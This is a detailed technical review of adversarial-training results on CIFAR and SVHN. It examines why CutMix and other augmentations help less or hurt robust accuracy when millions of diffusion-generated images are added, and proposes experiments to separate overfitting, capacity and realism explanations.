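CutMix and generated images each raise robust accuracy, and a training run can use both. Two experiments measured how much an augmentation helps when the training set already includes a million generated images. In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix to DDPM images, and robust accuracy rose in six of seven settings. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried five augmentations with EDM images, and none helped. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments share only one setting, and neither found a gain in robust accuracy there.

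### CutMix with DDPM images

Rebuffi and colleagues kept their recipe for generated images and trained the same networks with CutMix, drawing the patch's share of the image uniformly between 0 and 1. They again measured robust accuracy under AA+MT. For comparison, the table's last column gives CutMix's gain in robust accuracy without generated images. Rows use the ℓ∞ limit unless marked ℓ2.

| Dataset and network | Robust, DDPM | Robust, DDPM and CutMix | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | CutMix gain without generated images |
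|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.73% | 0.00 | +1.36 | +3.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 63.58% | 64.20% | +0.62 | +1.60 | +2.90 |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-28-10 | 77.37% | 78.69% | +1.32 | +1.55 | +3.56 |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-70-16 | 78.31% | 80.38% | +2.07 | +1.58 | +2.16 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 31.23% | 32.85% | +1.62 | +3.23 | +1.75 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 33.93% | 35.28% | +1.35 | +3.10 | +2.62 |
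| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 60.90% | 61.09% | +0.19 | +0.24 | +0.49 |

Most ablations use the setting in the first row, which is the only one where CutMix did not improve robust accuracy. Under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100, CutMix added between 1.3 and 2.1 points. The CIFAR-100 gains are slightly smaller under AutoAttack, at 1.25 points for WRN-28-10 and 1.15 for WRN-70-16. Clean accuracy rose in every row, by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 3 on CIFAR-100, so CutMix improved clean accuracy more consistently than robust accuracy.

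CutMix kept almost all of its original gain in two of the seven settings and lost all of it in one. It generally kept the least where the generated images had helped the most. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, DDPM images had raised robust accuracy by more than 6 points, and CutMix then added at most 0.62 points. Under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100, the images had added 2.5 to 4.8 points, which left more room for CutMix to improve accuracy. One would expect this pattern if the two methods partly correct the same errors. SVHN doesn't fit it, but CutMix helped little there even without the generated images.

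The gain also shrank as the rest of the recipe improved. Rebuffi and colleagues used an older set of WRN-70-16 models to check that their models were not just blocking the attack's gradients. Those older models scored 61.55% with DDPM images alone and 62.67% with DDPM images and CutMix, a gain of 1.12 points. The final models scored 2 points higher than the older ones when neither used CutMix, and adding CutMix improved them by only about half as much.

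Adding DDPM images to CutMix training raised robust accuracy by 2.0 to 4.1 points across the seven settings. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy fell from 62.97% to 62.41% on WRN-28-10 and from 65.76% to 63.56% on WRN-70-16. CutMix alone may therefore be the better choice for a CIFAR-100 model used mostly on ordinary images.

### Weak attacks overstate the gain

Rebuffi and colleagues published accuracy after each of AutoAttack's four attacks, starting with PGD on cross-entropy, and Gowal and colleagues did the same for the ℓ2 models without CutMix. Together these figures show how much of CutMix's apparent gain survives the stronger attacks:

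| CIFAR-10 setting | CutMix gain after the first attack | CutMix gain after all four |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ∞ | +1.35 | +0.63 |
| WRN-28-10, ℓ2 | +1.87 | +1.36 |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ2 | +2.46 | +2.03 |

In every case, the gain measured with the first attack alone is 0.4 to 0.7 points too high. The second attack, the targeted version of PGD, corrects most of this error. Comparing CutMix with another augmentation under PGD alone will probably overrate CutMix, and with a million generated images the bias can be larger than the effect being measured.

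### CutMix with real photographs

Rebuffi and colleagues also ran the test with 500,000 real images in place of the generated ones. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures that its creators have since withdrawn because some were offensive. A classifier had supplied the labels. Everything else was the same as in the test with generated images.

On WRN-28-10, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised clean accuracy from 89.42% to 89.90%. On WRN-70-16, it raised robust accuracy from 65.88% to 66.56% and clean accuracy from 90.51% to 92.23%. The larger model was the most robust on record at the time among models trained with outside data.

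Their explanation is that real photographs are more useful than patched images, and that the smaller network lacks the capacity to learn from both. The CIFAR-10 results with DDPM images are consistent with this, since WRN-70-16 gained more than WRN-28-10 under both threat models. On CIFAR-100, however, the smaller network gained slightly more. WRN-28-10 also gained 1.3 points under ℓ2, where it had to fit just as many patched and generated images. Capacity alone therefore cannot explain when CutMix helps, though it may matter when the ℓ∞ task on CIFAR-10 already strains the network's capacity.

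Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a deeper network, WRN-106-16, with DDPM images and CutMix. It reached 64.58%, only 0.38 points above WRN-70-16. There is no matching run without CutMix, so this result doesn't show whether the benefit of CutMix keeps growing with network size.

### Five augmentations with EDM images

Wang and colleagues compared augmentation schemes in a single setting. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ with 1 million EDM images, using their 400-epoch recipe with a batch size of 512 and β = 5 in the TRADES loss. The default augmentation was pad-and-crop with flips, and each of the other rows replaces it with a different scheme. PGD-40 is a 40-step PGD attack.

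| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 91.12% | 64.61% | 63.35% | – |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 64.54% | 63.30% | −0.05 |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 64.41% | 63.24% | −0.11 |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 64.39% | 63.12% | −0.23 |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 64.07% | 62.86% | −0.49 |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 64.34% | 62.81% | −0.54 |

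Cutout and IDBH perform about as well as the default recipe, whose results have a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs. The losses from AutoAugment and CutMix are about four times that standard deviation and are harder to attribute to chance. RandAugment falls in between. CutMix came last here, although without generated images it had been the best single augmentation that Rebuffi and colleagues tried on this network, well ahead of AutoAugment and RandAugment.

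Evaluating with PGD instead of AutoAttack would again have made CutMix look better. Under PGD-40, CutMix trails the default by 0.27 points and beats AutoAugment, but under AutoAttack the deficit doubles and CutMix ranks last. For each of the other four augmentations, the gap to the default differs by at most 0.1 points between the two attacks.

Wang and colleagues write that their findings contradict earlier research, but the contradiction in robust accuracy is small. On the same network, dataset and threat model, Rebuffi and colleagues measured no change from CutMix, and Wang and colleagues measured a loss of half a point. Rebuffi and colleagues reported gains only on other datasets, under ℓ2 or on the larger network, and the EDM comparison covers none of these.

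The results differ more on clean accuracy, which CutMix raised by 1.36 points with DDPM images and lowered by 0.04 points with EDM images. With the default augmentation, the EDM model already reached 91.12%, 3.8 points above the DDPM model with CutMix, so better images improved clean accuracy more than CutMix did.

For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the results differ by network. On WRN-28-10, CutMix changed robust accuracy by 0.00 points with DDPM images, −0.99 with photographs and −0.54 with EDM images. On WRN-70-16, it raised robust accuracy in both of the tests Rebuffi and colleagues ran and in their older set of models. Neither group published a WRN-70-16 comparison with EDM images, which would be the most relevant one for training a large model today.

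### CutMix in the PyTorch reimplementation

A year before the EDM experiment, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) left CutMix out of their runs. Their paper, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, proposes a new loss for adversarial training, which they tested using the 1 million DDPM images that DeepMind had released and a public PyTorch reimplementation of Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe. They explain that the effectiveness of CutMix "may rely on the specific implementation of parallel computing" and needs further study. They give no figures for CutMix, so this is a warning about reproducibility rather than evidence that CutMix failed.

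They do not say which part of parallel computing they mean, but two possibilities are plausible. When several processors share a batch, each may choose CutMix partners only from its own portion, and each may compute its own batch-normalisation averages. DeepMind's runs with generated images split each batch of 1,024 images across 32 processor cores, or 32 images per core. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on four graphics processors with a batch size of 512, or 128 images per processor. The same code could therefore mix images from much smaller groups in DeepMind's setup.

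The 2022 doubts about CutMix and the 2023 negative result are not independent, because the two papers share three authors and build on the same PyTorch code. All the positive results in this setting come from DeepMind, which used a different codebase. Neither group has tested CutMix in the other's code.

### CutMix compared with other changes to the recipe

CutMix is one of several ways to improve a recipe that already has a million generated images. Another is the loss that Pang and colleagues propose, which keeps the structure of TRADES but replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with squared error, the sum of the squared differences between two lists of probabilities. A third is to replace the DDPM images with EDM images. The table compares all three changes under AutoAttack. Only the second column uses CutMix, and the squared-error runs use β = 4.

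| Dataset and network | DDPM | DDPM and CutMix | DDPM and squared error | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.75% | 61.51% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 63.62% | 64.25% | 63.74% | 65.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-28-10 | 77.44% | 78.80% | 78.10% | 79.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-70-16 | 78.39% | 80.42% | – | 81.16% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 30.81% | 32.06% | 31.40% | 35.65% |
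| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 33.49% | 34.64% | 33.65% | 38.69% |

The new, better images gave the highest robust accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-100 they raised it about four times as much as CutMix did. Under ℓ2 on WRN-70-16, however, CutMix with the old images came within 0.74 points of the new images, which is a good result for a change that needs no new diffusion model.

CutMix gave higher robust accuracy than squared error in four of the five settings where both have a result. The exception is WRN-28-10 under ℓ∞, the most common test case. Their clean accuracy never differed by more than 1 point.

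This table doesn't isolate the effect of each change, because the runs also differ in training. The last two columns come from runs with a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs, and the first two from runs with a batch size of 1,024. The EDM runs also used label smoothing and class-conditional generation. Any of these differences could account for an advantage of half a point.

The weight β that TRADES gives to its penalty on unstable predictions also affects clean accuracy. In the squared-error runs on WRN-28-10, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 60.78% and 60.89%. This 1.96-point gain is larger than the 1.36 points that CutMix added on the same network. Lowering β is worth trying before CutMix if the goal is higher clean accuracy, because it doesn't require changing the data pipeline.

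### Which 2021 paper reports the combination

Later papers credit different sources for the result of combining CutMix with DDPM images, which can send a reader to a paper that doesn't contain it. The combined runs are in the March 2021 preprint *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which later became two NeurIPS papers. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, by Rebuffi and colleagues, keeps the augmentation experiments and drops generated images from the main study. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal and colleagues, keeps the generated images but includes no run that combines them with CutMix, which appears only in the comparison of how close new images are to old ones.

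Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit Gowal and colleagues with showing that CutMix is compatible with generated data. Pang and colleagues cite a NeurIPS paper under the preprint's title, but neither conference paper has that title.

The mix-up also affects how to read published comparisons. Pang and colleagues list the DDPM results of Rebuffi and colleagues without CutMix, while Wang and colleagues list those with CutMix under the same authors' names. Robust accuracy for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 60.73% in both lists, so readers can distinguish the two models only by clean accuracy, which is 85.97% without CutMix and 87.33% with it.

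Wang and colleagues trained their own models in these comparisons without CutMix, so their tables compare EDM images under the default augmentation with DDPM images under CutMix. This understates the value of the better EDM images wherever CutMix had helped the DDPM models. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-28-10 and 1 million images, their model leads the listed DDPM result by 3.59 points and the DDPM model trained without CutMix by 4.84 points.

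### TrivialAugment, MixUp and other untested cases

Neither experiment included TrivialAugment or MixUp with generated images. The closest results for TrivialAugment come from RandAugment and AutoAugment, which use many of the same image operations and lost 0.23 and 0.49 points with EDM images. Without generated images, Li and Spratling found TrivialAugment slightly less robust than AutoAugment on both of their networks. A gain from TrivialAugment on WRN-28-10 under ℓ∞ would therefore be surprising, but I infer this from related methods tested with other training recipes.

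MixUp is harder to judge. Like CutMix, it mixes labels as well as images, so it might help in the same settings. But its gain without generated images was only about a third of CutMix's, so there is less gain to keep when generated images are added. Neither experiment included the best scheme without generated images on WRN-28-10, which combines CutMix with a reduced RandAugment.

Both experiments used only wide residual networks. Their results may not carry over to a ResNet-18, which lost clean accuracy with CutMix even without generated images, or to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches and may react differently to a pasted rectangle. Neither experiment tested augmentation on TinyImageNet, although both research groups trained on it in other experiments.

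The most useful missing comparison is CutMix with EDM images under ℓ2 or on CIFAR-100. With DDPM images, CutMix added more than a point of robust accuracy in all four of those settings, but Wang and colleagues used only the default augmentation when they trained the same networks there with EDM images. Their result for WRN-28-10 under ℓ∞ is a good reason to leave CutMix out of that recipe, but the DDPM results make it the first augmentation to test on CIFAR-100 or under ℓ2.

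## Finding out why an augmentation stops helping

In the one setting they shared, CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ with WRN-28-10, neither Wang and colleagues nor Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix raised robust accuracy when training included generated images. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present their results as contradicting earlier research.

Even the half-point disagreement in that setting may be noise. Reruns without generated images varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points. If the DDPM runs varied as much, the measured change of 0.00 is uncertain by nearly half a point, and the true effect could be the same small loss in both groups' experiments.

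That leaves unexplained why CutMix adds 3 points to this network without generated images but nothing with them, and why it still helps under ℓ2, on CIFAR-100 and on the larger network.

### Differences between the two recipes

Several differences in the recipes could have affected CutMix in the shared setting:

| Setting | DDPM runs | EDM runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of generated images | Assigned by a classifier | Class requested from the generator |
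| Label smoothing | None described | 0.1 |
| Selection from 5 million images | Described in one paper but not the other | Highest-scoring 20% per class |
| Epochs | 400 or 800, depending on the paper | 400 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Averaging decay rate | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Main span of the weight average | 4 epochs | 2 epochs |
| Code | DeepMind's own | Public PyTorch reimplementation |

**Labels.** CutMix may help more when some labels are wrong, because a wrong label then has only part of the weight in each mixed image. This would fit CIFAR-100, where the labelling classifier is wrong on a fifth of test images and CutMix kept much of its gain. It doesn't explain the ℓ2 gains on CIFAR-10, because those runs used the same kind of labels as the ℓ∞ runs. Class-conditional generation may also already provide some of the clean accuracy that CutMix would otherwise add. In the EDM experiments,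 class-conditional generation raised clean accuracy from 89.76% to 91.12%, the same 1.36-point gain that CutMix gave the DDPM recipe.

**Label smoothing.** Wang and colleagues tried five strengths of label smoothing with the default augmentation. Robust accuracy was 62.83% without smoothing, peaked at 63.35% with a strength of 0.1, and fell to 62.87% at 0.4. CutMix softens labels further. When a patch covers a quarter of the image, smoothing of 0.1 leaves the main class with a probability of 0.685, about the same as smoothing of 0.35 alone. Too much softening could account for part of the half-point loss. The comparison is imperfect because CutMix moves probability to a class that is in the picture. A CutMix run without smoothing would show whether softening contributes to the loss.

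Selecting only confidently classified images makes a pasted patch more likely to show part of the labelled object, but it also makes the images less varied. Selection raised the FID of the DDPM samples from 3.28 to 6.84, so the selected images were further from the real distribution. If the DDPM runs did use selected images, CutMix had more missing variety to restore.

**Epochs and batch size.** Patched images take longer to fit, so 800 epochs would have favoured CutMix in the DDPM runs. If the true figure is 400, both groups processed the same number of images. Batch size matters little for the default augmentation. With 5 million EDM images, doubling it from 512 to 1,024 raised robust accuracy by only 0.08 points.

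**Weight averaging.** Neither group tested CutMix with generated images at the decay rate of 0.999 (about 10 epochs) that had suited it best without them. The learning-rate schedule may matter even more. Without generated images, Rebuffi and colleagues kept the learning rate at a tenth of its initial value for the last third of training, so the weights kept moving and averaging had different snapshots to combine. With generated images, they used cosine decay to zero. When a fraction s of training remains, the learning rate as a share of its initial value is

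½ (1 − cos πs) ≈ (πs/2)²

In the last 200 of 19,500 steps, the learning rate is less than 0.03% of its peak, so the weights barely move and averaging the last snapshots adds almost nothing. In a test with a fixed patch size and no generated images, averaging had added 3.14 points to CutMix, so the change of schedule alone could have removed part of CutMix's advantage. The schedule cannot be the whole reason, because CutMix still helped in the ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 runs, which used the same schedule.

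**Code.** An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the rest of the recipe matters. They also trained on images from an older, unconditional diffusion model with an FID of 2.98, close to DDPM's 3.28. Robust accuracy was 61.46%, compared with 60.73% in the DeepMind run, and clean accuracy was 88.09%, compared with 85.97%. On images of similar quality, the two recipes differ by only 0.7 points of robust accuracy, and label smoothing could account for most of that. The PyTorch code evidently works well with the default augmentation, but it could still have a problem specific to CutMix.

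### Generated images already prevent overfitting

One explanation is that CutMix helped by preventing robust overfitting, which generated images also prevent. Wang and colleagues recorded when the best checkpoint occurred in a 400-epoch run and how far robust accuracy fell between that checkpoint and the end of training. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Generated images | Epoch of best checkpoint | Fall under AutoAttack, in points |
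|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 395 | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 395 | 0.02 |

Avoiding the late fall makes the later epochs useful, but does not in itself improve the reported score, because published comparisons use early stopping. Without generated images, the last 309 of the 400 epochs contribute nothing to the selected model. CutMix keeps the snapshots from those epochs stable enough to average, as do half a million generated images. If this was CutMix's main benefit, its gain should shrink along with the late fall and disappear by about 500,000 images.

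The results on WRN-28-10 under ℓ∞ fit this well. Adding DDPM images stopped the network from overfitting, and CutMix then gave no further benefit. Adding 500,000 real photographs also stopped overfitting, and Rebuffi and colleagues found that weight averaging still raised robust accuracy without CutMix. This suggests that weight averaging needs stable snapshots, but that they can be stable without CutMix.

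The explanation also implies that CutMix should still help a network trained with BigGAN or VDVAE images, because DDPM was the only one of the three generators in the March 2021 experiments that prevented overfitting. Neither group tested this prediction.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* offers a theoretical reason why two remedies for overfitting might not add up. The usual robust error, R, compares the network's prediction on a perturbed image with the true class probabilities of the original image. The paper defines a second error, R*, which uses the true probabilities of the perturbed image instead. If a distance metric measures the difference between probabilities, then

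|R − C| ≤ R* ≤ R + C

C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the perturbation limit, averaged over images. Training lowers R, and once R drops below C, the lower bound on R* starts to rise and further training can make the network worse as measured by R*. In a toy problem with one-dimensional inputs, R* began to rise after about 100 training steps, when R had reached C.

Generated images and augmentation both make the training set harder to fit, which keeps R from falling too far. If a million generated images already keep R above C, adding CutMix only raises R further. However, nobody can compute C for CIFAR-10, and the paper offers its explanation of overfitting only as a suggestion.

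A 2025 theory leads to a similar expectation by a different route. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* proves that, under its assumptions, augmentations that cover the area around each training image lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It then derives a limit on the error on new data, which includes the term

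√( (v · log(N/v) + log(M/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training samples, v measures the complexity of the classifier, and the limit holds with probability 1−δ. M is the number of small regions needed to cover the space of possible weights, and augmentation reduces it by allowing larger regions. Adding a million generated images to CIFAR-10 multiplies N by 21, which reduces M's contribution to the limit by a factor of roughly √21, or 4.6. The most that augmentation can further reduce this contribution shrinks by about the same factor.

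The theory indicates the direction of the effect, but its limit on the error is too loose to use. The logarithm of M grows with the number of weights, so for a network with 36 million weights the limit is far above 100%. The theory also excludes augmentations that change labels, such as CutMix and MixUp.

The paper's own experiments show that flatter minima do not guarantee robustness. On CIFAR-10, adding AugMix to adversarial training with a single-step attack made the minimum flatter by all three measures used. The error under an ℓ2 attack fell from 69.24% to 62.86%, but the error under an ℓ∞ attack rose from 94.55% to 98.40%. This resembles the CutMix results, where only the ℓ2 gain remained. The evidence is weak, though, because the baseline had hardly learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks, withstanding only 5% of them.

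The ℓ2 results are the main problem for the overfitting explanation. Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much milder under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. If CutMix worked mainly by preventing overfitting, its gain should have been smaller under ℓ2 and should have disappeared once generated images were added. Instead, on WRN-28-10, CutMix gained more under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞ and kept over a third of its ℓ2 gain with DDPM images. On WRN-70-16, it kept nearly all of its ℓ2 gain. Overfitting might have persisted in those runs despite the generated images, but neither group published how much robust accuracy fell late in training.

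The explanation also doesn't account for losses. If overfitting is already gone, an augmentation that prevents it should be harmless, but CutMix lost 0.54 points with EDM images and 0.99 with photographs.

### The network has no capacity to spare

Another explanation is that the network is now underfitting, so harder training images use up capacity that it needs for ordinary ones. If so, CutMix should hurt small networks and help large ones. The most demanding augmentations should hurt most, and augmentation should be more likely to help on easier tasks.

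WRN-28-10 shows clear signs of underfitting with a million EDM images. Its best checkpoint comes at the end of training. Increasing the number of images from 1 million to 50 million without training longer adds only 1.2 points, and Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to limited capacity. Switching to WRN-70-16 with the same million images adds 2.2 points. Raising the TRADES coefficient β from 5 to 8 penalises unstable predictions more heavily, but it leaves robust accuracy practically unchanged (63.35% and 63.19%) and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

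CutMix usually helped the larger network more. The larger network gained more in two of the three comparisons with DDPM images, and it was the only one to benefit with photographs. Capacity can also explain the difference between threat models. When trained on DDPM images, WRN-28-10 withstands 77% of ℓ2 attacks but only 61% of ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 task probably leaves more capacity for learning patched images.

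Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of network capacity in a controlled setting. They treated BigGAN images as the real data and trained classifiers on a mixture of 99% blurry Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images. When the BigGAN images covered all ten classes, WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than ResNet-18 on unseen BigGAN images. The larger network was much better at learning from a few realistic images among many unrealistic ones. Training with CutMix is a similar task, with a less extreme mixture.

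In their ImageNet runs, with ℓ∞ perturbations limited to 4/255, a larger network also gained more from extra images. Adding 5 million DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 0.18 points for ResNet-50 and by 0.86 points for the deeper ResNet-152. However, the gain for ResNet-152 was 2.27 points after 100 epochs and 0.86 after 200, whereas an underfitting network should benefit more from extra images when it trains for longer.

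The capacity explanation fits CIFAR-100 less well. CIFAR-100 is a much harder task, and WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images withstands only 31% of attacks on it, yet that network gained slightly more from CutMix than WRN-70-16 did.

The clean accuracy results are also hard to explain by a lack of capacity. CutMix without generated images lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, as one would expect if the network were overloaded. But when Rebuffi and colleagues combined CutMix with DDPM images, the clean accuracy of WRN-28-10 rose in every setting. If that network lacked capacity, the shortage affected only its performance under attack.

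### Augmented images are too far from real ones

The remaining explanation is that augmented images are less realistic than good generated ones. A patched or recoloured picture is unlike anything in the test set, while a good diffusion model produces pictures that could almost have come from it. When real images are scarce, the variety that augmentation adds outweighs this lack of realism, but when good generated images are plentiful, it mainly replaces realistic pictures with unrealistic ones. If so, augmentation should help less as the generated images improve.

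On WRN-28-10 under ℓ∞, the results are broadly in line with this:

| Added images | FID | Change from CutMix, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.28, or 6.84 after selection | 0.00 |
| EDM | 1.82 | −0.54 |
| Real photographs | 2.80 | −0.99 |

CutMix hurt only with the two better sources of generated images. FID does not rank those two correctly, but the experiments also used different code and training settings. CIFAR-100 fits this pattern too, since its DDPM images were worse (FID 5.58) and CutMix still helped.

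The ℓ2 results don't fit an explanation based on the distance between the training and test images, because that distance doesn't depend on how the attacker measures a perturbation. If that distance were the cause, CutMix should have had a similar effect under both threat models with the same network and the same DDPM images, but it helped only under ℓ2.

Very unrealistic images can also be useful. The blurry Gaussian images almost never have a real picture as their nearest neighbour, yet adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The best mixture contained 80% real images, and accuracy dropped when the real share fell below half. Applying CutMix to every image leaves almost no ordinary pictures in the batch, so applying it to a fifth of the images might work better than applying it to all or none, even if distance from real images is the main problem.

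Gowal and colleagues study in theory when training on generated images can match training on the true distribution. How closely the generated images must follow that distribution depends on the network's capacity. If capacity is limited, it is enough that the labels are correct and the generated images follow the true distribution. A network of unlimited capacity doesn't need the distributions to match, as long as the generated images cover every kind of real picture and none lies within the perturbation limit of a real picture with a different label.

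CutMix images do not follow the true distribution, but CutMix with a randomly sized patch leaves some pictures almost untouched, so it probably preserves coverage. It should therefore harm only networks without spare capacity. This combination explains the ℓ2 results, which distance alone cannot, and why photographs made CutMix harmful only on the smaller network.

The evidence suggests that CutMix loses most of its 3-point gain on WRN-28-10 because generated images already prevent overfitting. Limited capacity combined with unrealistic images better explains the small losses that remain. CIFAR-100 is the least settled case. CutMix still helps there, and worse generated images, wrong labels or remaining overfitting could each explain why.

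### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each experiment below compares CutMix with the default augmentation on CIFAR-10 using EDM images, under ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise. Each of the last three columns gives the expected result if only that column's explanation applied.

| Experiment | Overfitting | Capacity | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 with 50,000 to 1 million images | Gain shrinks to zero by about 500,000 and stays there | Gain turns into a loss that grows with the number of images | Effect depends little on the number of images |
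| WRN-28-10 with images from 5, 10 and 20 sampling steps | Gain only where accuracy still falls late in training | Similar effect at every quality | Gain with the worst images, loss with the best |
| WRN-70-16 with 1 million images | Gain only if this network still overfits | Loss turns into a gain | Loss remains |
| WRN-28-10 with 1 million images under ℓ2 | Gain only if accuracy still falls late in training | Gain, because the task is easier | Loss, as under ℓ∞ |

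Testing the overfitting explanation requires robust accuracy at both the best checkpoint and the end of training for all of these runs. Keeping a second weight average with a decay rate of 0.999 would also show whether CutMix needs a longer average. This takes extra memory but no extra training run, though cosine decay may hide the benefit of a longer average.

The ℓ2 experiment is the best one to start with because it uses the existing images and the smaller network, and because the capacity and distance explanations predict opposite results. Wang and colleagues report 3.45 minutes per epoch for WRN-28-10 on four A100 GPUs with a batch size of 2,048. At that speed, two 400-epoch runs take about 184 GPU-hours. The same comparison on WRN-70-16 would take about 1,060 GPU-hours, at their reported 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight GPUs.

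## Setting the augmentation when tens of millions of images are available

The strongest CIFAR-10 recipes use 20 million to 300 million generated images. In most of them, the augmentation appears to have been copied from an earlier recipe without being retested.

### The current best results

The top CIFAR-10 entry under ℓ∞ on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack, is WRN-94-16, a wide residual network with 366 million parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million images from EDM and two newer generators in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation,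 so it shows no real gain over the original network.

A vision transformer has since scored higher, although it is not among the leaderboard's top three. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-L/2, which has 302 million parameters and divides each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. With the 50 million EDM images released by Wang and colleagues, it reached 74.97% robust accuracy (74.94% in the paper's main results table) and 95.76% clean accuracy. The same architecture reached 86.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, compared with 84.86% for the best network of Wang and colleagues, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.67%.

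The practical ceiling on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks is probably nearer 90% than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 perturbed images that their network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. People make errors because some perturbations make an image ambiguous or turn it into a convincing picture of another class.

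The newest of these recipes also uses the diffusion model as a teacher. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) adds a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features on an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features on a slightly noisy copy of the original. With 50 million images, this raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/2, a smaller transformer with 85 million parameters, from 71.31% to 72.03%. With 20 million images, it raised that of WRN-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86%.

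### Tested choices and inherited defaults

The table lists the augmentation in each large recipe. All the scores are for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

| Recipe | Generated images | Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Augmentation | Averaging decay rate | Augmentation ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 66.11% | Probably crops and flips | 0.995 in runs with 1 million images | No CutMix run |
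| Wang and colleagues | 20 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.31% | Pad-and-crop with flips | 0.995 | Only with 1 million images |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 70.69% | Pad-and-crop with flips | 0.995 | None on this network |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million, three generators | WRN-94-16 | 10,000 | 73.71% | Not named | 0.995 | None |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% | Not named | Not given | None |
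| Huang, Chen and Lin | 50 million, EDM | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 72.03% | Not named | Not given | None |

The entry for Gowal and colleagues is an inference. They write that augmentations beyond random flips and crops had been unsuccessful in adversarial training, and give this as a reason for using generated images.

The last three recipes all build on the setup of Wang and colleagues, so each probably uses pad-and-crop with flips. Bartoldson and colleagues list the attack steps, label smoothing, loss, optimiser and averaging decay rate they took from that setup, but they don't mention augmentation. Readers could check their released code to confirm which augmentation they used.

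The experimental support for this shared default is therefore narrow. Wang and colleagues' comparison of five augmentations justifies it for runs like theirs, with 1 million images on WRN-28-10 under ℓ∞. The default was carried over to larger networks, longer training, ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 without such a comparison, even though CutMix had helped under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100 with DDPM images.

The vision transformer results suggest that settings may not carry over from one architecture to another. Wu and colleagues found that ViT-B/2 did best with a TRADES coefficient β of 3, whereas WRN-28-10 had done best with 5. The transformer reached 75.06% clean accuracy with the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, and 94.35% with a newer one, Lion. Even heavy label smoothing barely changed the transformer's robust accuracy, which stayed between 70.88% and 71.07% at every strength from 0.1 to 0.4,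 while WRN-28-10 lost half a point over the same range. If over-softened labels explain part of CutMix's loss on WRN-28-10, that part should be smaller on a transformer.

Computing time explains only some of the missing tests. At the speeds that Wu and colleagues report, the 10,000-epoch ViT-L/2 run took about 43 hours on a large TPU system, but a 2,000-epoch ViT-B/2 run took less than 3. They used ViT-B/2 to compare label smoothing, β and the share of real images across about twenty settings. Testing CutMix as well would have taken no longer per setting.

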